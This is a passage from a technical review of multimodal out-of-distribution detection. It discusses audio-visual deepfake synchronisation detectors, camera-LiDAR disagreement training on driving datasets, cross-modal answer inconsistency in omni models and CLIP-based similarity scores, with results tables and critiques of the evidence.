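3. The detector flags a new video if the second model gives its sequence of features a low probability.

Looking at the whole sequence is useful because some genuine videos have a constant delay between picture and sound. If the sound is always 80 milliseconds late, the recording equipment is a likely cause, but if the delay jumps between 0 and 200 milliseconds within a sentence, someone may have altered the lips or the voice. The method detected manipulated speech well without training on any forgeries.

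Detectors trained on forgeries can learn a much simpler cue. In *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2025) found that forged videos in the widely used datasets FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M begin with a very brief silence. This silence alone separates real from forged videos almost perfectly. Earlier detectors that used sound had relied on it and performed worse when it was removed. Smeu and colleagues recommend training on genuine videos only, as Feng, Chen and Owens did, so that a detector cannot learn what the forgeries in a particular dataset have in common.

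However, training on genuine videos does not remove the shortcut from the test. A synchronisation detector may flag a video because someone's lips move during the opening silence. Trimming the start of every test video is a simple way to check for this. MultiOOD's Far-OOD tests have a similar weakness, since a change of soundtrack or camera work can also reveal which clips are unknown.

Synchronisation is also a different kind of agreement from agreement between classifiers in action recognition. In a genuine recording, sound and picture are physically linked even if the action is unknown. When someone strikes a metal post with a sword, the clang comes at the moment of impact whether or not "sword" is a known class, so a synchronisation detector should accept the clip. Success at detecting forgeries therefore shows that a mismatch can reveal a broken link between two recordings, but it is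 weak evidence that classifiers will disagree about new classes.

### Cameras and LiDAR on the road

LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Unlike optical flow, it measures the scene independently of the camera, so a camera paired with LiDAR is a better test of disagreement between independent sensors. The two can also disagree about familiar things. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus may look like a pedestrian in the camera image, while LiDAR measures a flat surface.

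Liu et al. compared several training methods on SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, two datasets recorded from cars. The network assigns a class to each LiDAR point, and every unknown class is a type of vehicle. They also built a simulated test, CARLA-OOD. The table gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Training | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | CARLA-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary late fusion | 53.43 / 86.98 | 47.55 / 82.60 | 98.83 / 57.24 |
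| xMUDA | 55.37 / 89.67 | 44.32 / 83.47 | 97.00 / 57.86 |
| A2D | 49.02 / 91.12 | 44.27 / 83.43 | 97.98 / 64.21 |
| NP-Mix | 48.57 / 90.93 | 41.69 / 84.88 | 41.81 / 88.45 |
| Feature Mixing | 38.10 / 91.47 | 40.48 / 86.83 | 25.85 / 92.98 |
| xMUDA and Feature Mixing | 36.63 / 91.54 | 39.49 / 85.29 | 30.35 / 92.45 |
| A2D and Feature Mixing | 31.76 / 92.83 | 32.92 / 87.55 | 25.95 / 93.37 |

A2D, which trains the camera and LiDAR heads to make different predictions for the incorrect classes, lowers FPR95 by 4.4 points on SemanticKITTI and 3.3 points on nuScenes. It therefore also helps outside video and optical flow, though only modestly.

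Unlike A2D, xMUDA encourages agreement by pulling each sensor's prediction towards the fused one. The two methods perform almost equally on nuScenes, which suggests that much of A2D's benefit there does not depend on disagreement. On SemanticKITTI, xMUDA raises FPR95 slightly but also raises AUROC. When training includes Feature Mixing, A2D has the lower FPR95 on all three datasets, by 4 to 7 points. Pushing the heads apart therefore seems to work better than pulling them together, but both can help.

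This is not quite the reversed-sign experiment needed to answer the question for A2D, because xMUDA compares complete predictions, including the correct class, and Liu et al. gave its loss half the weight of A2D's. They also report only a single figure for each result, with no measure of variation between runs.

These experiments separate the effect of A2D from that of Feature Mixing, which the action-recognition experiments did not. Feature Mixing, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on scrambled features, lowers FPR95 by 15.3 points on SemanticKITTI and 7.1 on nuScenes without a disagreement loss. Adding A2D lowers it by another 6.3 and 7.6 points, respectively. The two methods seem to contribute different things on real driving data.

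On nuScenes, adding A2D reduces the area under the precision-recall curve from 38.80% to 29.39%, a drop that FPR95 does not show. This measure averages the share of flagged points that are really unknown across thresholds, so false alarms among the most suspicious points lower it considerably. A driving system that brakes only for the strongest alarms might do better without A2D. On SemanticKITTI, however, A2D raises the same measure from 58.74% to 61.99%.

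All these tests use the fused head's largest logit as the score. Liu et al. also tried MSP, Energy, GEN and entropy on the SemanticKITTI network trained with A2D and Feature Mixing, and FPR95 stayed between 31.76% and 33.00%. None of these scores compares the camera's prediction with the LiDAR's. So even with separate sensors, the evidence covers disagreement only as a training method, not as a sign of unfamiliar inputs.

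### Unknown objects that were present in training

On SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, the "unknown" vehicles also appear in the training scenes. The developers remove the vehicles' labels and leave those points out of the loss, but the network still processes them. Liu et al. warn that the network may learn what vehicles look like anyway. Cars are also poor stand-ins for the rare obstacles that matter most in practice.

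Difficulty on SemanticKITTI depends heavily on which classes are unknown. With A2D alone, FPR95 was 71.15% when roads, pavements and other ground surfaces were unknown, 37.97% for vegetation and terrain, and 23.50% for buildings and other structures. Adding Feature Mixing lowered these to 36.30%, 20.60% and 18.05%. Liu et al. did not run ordinary training on these splits, so A2D's contribution there is not known.

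CARLA-OOD avoids the problem by using objects absent from the training data. Liu et al. used 7,000 frames from KITTI-CARLA, a dataset made with the CARLA driving simulator, for training and validation. They then placed 34 kinds of unfamiliar object in front of the simulated car and recorded 245 pairs of camera images and LiDAR scans across five maps and six kinds of weather.

Without artificial outliers, ordinary training, xMUDA and A2D all had an FPR95 between 97% and 99%, slightly worse than ranking points at random. A2D improved the overall ranking somewhat, raising AUROC from 57.24% to 64.21%, but this didn't help at the threshold where a detector accepts nearly all known points. Feature Mixing, which creates artificial outliers, lowered FPR95 to 25.85%, and adding A2D left it practically unchanged at 25.95%.

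This is the clearest case in which disagreement training barely improves FPR95, but it comes from a small simulated dataset. Each of the 245 samples contains many points, although points on the same object are not independent examples. Every scene has an object in front of the car. The varied weather also exposes the network to unfamiliar conditions, but most of the surroundings are not new, because four of the five maps also supplied training or validation frames. A proper test would need unfamiliar obstacles recorded with both sensors on roads the network has not seen.

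### Colour and depth

Doorenbos and colleagues tested their detector on a dataset of objects recorded in colour and depth. They treated half of its 50 categories as known and the rest as unknown, and kept the settings they had used for action recognition. Their detector reached an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 97.4% for the best standard detectors on DPU networks and 95.4% for the best detector that combines features with classifier output.

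With the 0.8-point gain, the detector wrongly ranks 1.8% of pairs of known and unknown objects instead of 2.6%, almost a third fewer errors. However, the published result covers only one dataset and one split, with no FPR95 or variation between runs. It also comes from the complete detector, in which the fusion gap added little on video. Testing the detector without the fusion gap would show whether comparing the fused head with the colour and depth heads helps here.

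The dataset may also be fairly easy. It contains many views of the same objects, and standard detectors already separate known from unknown categories well. Depth, unlike optical flow, is a separate measurement, but with results already this good, the test can't show much of what depth adds.

### One question, asked with a sound or a picture

Some large models, called "omni models", accept text, images and audio in a single network. They have no separate head for each modality, but a researcher can ask the same question once with a sound and once with a picture, and compare the answers. Cho and Park (2026) did this with three models in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*. Each question had the same four possible answers in both versions. The table shows how often a model changed its answer.

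| Model | "External" questions (1,350) | "Spatial" questions (465) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 70% |

Two independent random guesses among four answers would differ 75% of the time, and some of these models come close to that rate. These are ordinary benchmark questions with a correct answer among the choices, and Cho and Park did not test unfamiliar inputs. A detector that treated disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input would flag 23% to 70% of these questions.

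Cho and Park also looked for where the disagreement appears inside the network. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's answer from its hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes just before it answers. With four possible answers, the probe needs only three directions in the hidden state, which they call the answer subspace.

Cho and Park then trained a second probe to predict whether the sound and picture versions would get different answers. In the final layer, its accuracy was 50% to 65% using only the answer subspace, and 66% to 73% using only the rest of the state. Chance is 50%, because the measure gives agreement and disagreement equal weight. Most of the useful information lay in two directions. They conclude that information predicting disagreement lies mainly outside the answer subspace.

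The type of probe explains part of this result. A linear probe adds up evidence from the two versions, but a sum can't reliably show whether two answers differ. If the only answers are 0 and 1, the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) disagree while (0, 0) and (1, 1) agree, and no straight line separates the two groups. The answer subspace does contain the information needed to detect disagreement, and reading each answer from it and then comparing the two would work much better. Each reading matched the model's actual answer at least 93.7% of the time, in every model and for both kinds of question, so comparing the two readings would correctly classify at least 89% of the questions.

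Cho and Park also changed the hidden state directly. A large shift within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of answers, while an equally large shift in the two disagreement directions changed at most 5%. When they shifted the answer subspace for only one version of a question, 77% to 100% of previously matching answers became different. When they shifted it for both versions, only 5% to 25% did. But these shifts were 40 times the normal spread of values in the subspace, and the contrast disappeared with shifts of 5 times the spread or less.

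The two disagreement directions may add little as a warning signal, because the probe needs the hidden states from both versions of a question, and a developer who has run both could simply compare the answers. Cho and Park add that the directions may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is. If so, they would resemble the disagreement on misclassified known actions and would not identify unfamiliar inputs.

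### Why matching a class name is different

Image-text detectors use agreement in yet another sense. A network such as CLIP turns an image into a list of features z and each class name into a list tᶜ, both of length 1. The similarity between them is

Sᶜ = z · tᶜ,

the sum of the products of matching entries. A simple detector accepts the image if its highest similarity to any class name is large enough.

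An ordinary classifier computes its logits the same way, except that it uses learned weights instead of text features. A low similarity, like a low logit, therefore means that the image fits the known classes badly. It cannot mean that two observations of an event conflict, because the image is the only observation.

Two predictions from different recordings can conflict even when each fits a known class well. The next table compares the two signals in four cases.

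| Input | Highest similarity between the frames and a class name | Distance between video and audio predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Known action with its own sound | High | Usually small |
| Known action with unrelated music | High | Often large |
| Unknown action that looks and sounds like a known one | High | Small |
| Unknown action unlike any known class | Low | Small if both heads are unsure |

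Similarity to class names handles the second case better because the music does not affect it. It may also catch the fourth, where two uncertain heads can make almost identical predictions. Disagreement could help with an unknown action that looks like one known class and sounds like another. Neither signal solves the third case. Good results with image-text similarity are therefore evidence about confidence in a match, and provide little evidence about disagreement between predictions.

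*Beyond Raw Similarity* adds a comparison of its own. It keeps a pretrained version of the image and text features, z₀ and t₀, and trains adapted versions, zₐ and tₐ, on a few examples of the known classes. The score for each class is

(z₀ + zₐ) · (t₀ + tₐ),

which is the sum of four similarities. If the two image versions point in different directions, their sum is shorter. At an angle of 60°, for example, its length is 1.73 instead of 2, which lowers the highest score the image can reach. The text versions depend only on the class, so for a given class, only the angle between the image versions can vary from one test image to the next.

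Combining all four similarities worked much better than using only the two matched ones (pretrained with pretrained and adapted with adapted). Leaving out only the pretrained-with-pretrained similarity made little difference. The table gives average FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as the known data. The first group of unknown images is far from ImageNet's classes, and the second is closer.

| Similarities used | Four distant datasets | Three closer datasets |
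|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained image with pretrained text | 42.63% | 58.77% |
| Adapted image with adapted text | 45.88% | 65.11% |
| Both of these | 46.61% | 68.69% |
| All except pretrained image with pretrained text | 19.86% | 41.61% |
| All four | 18.53% | 41.32% |

Adding the two matched similarities together does not help, so averaging two scores does not fully explain the gain. The gain must depend on the mixed terms, which compare the pretrained version of one modality with the adapted version of the other. These terms also affect training by keeping the adapted features close to the pretrained ones, so the improvement could come from better features, from the penalty on disagreement, or from both.

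The paper's theorem does little to settle this. It guarantees a threshold between two kinds of input if the pretrained and adapted image features differ by more than twice the largest angle between image and text features in a well-matched pair. In CLIP, even a matching image and name typically have a cosine of only about 0.3, or an angle of about 73°. The two sets of image features would then have to differ by more than 145°, which is nearly opposite. A more useful test would measure the angle between pretrained and adapted features for known and unknown images, and check whether it separates the two groups when the images are equally similar to a class name and that similarity is high.
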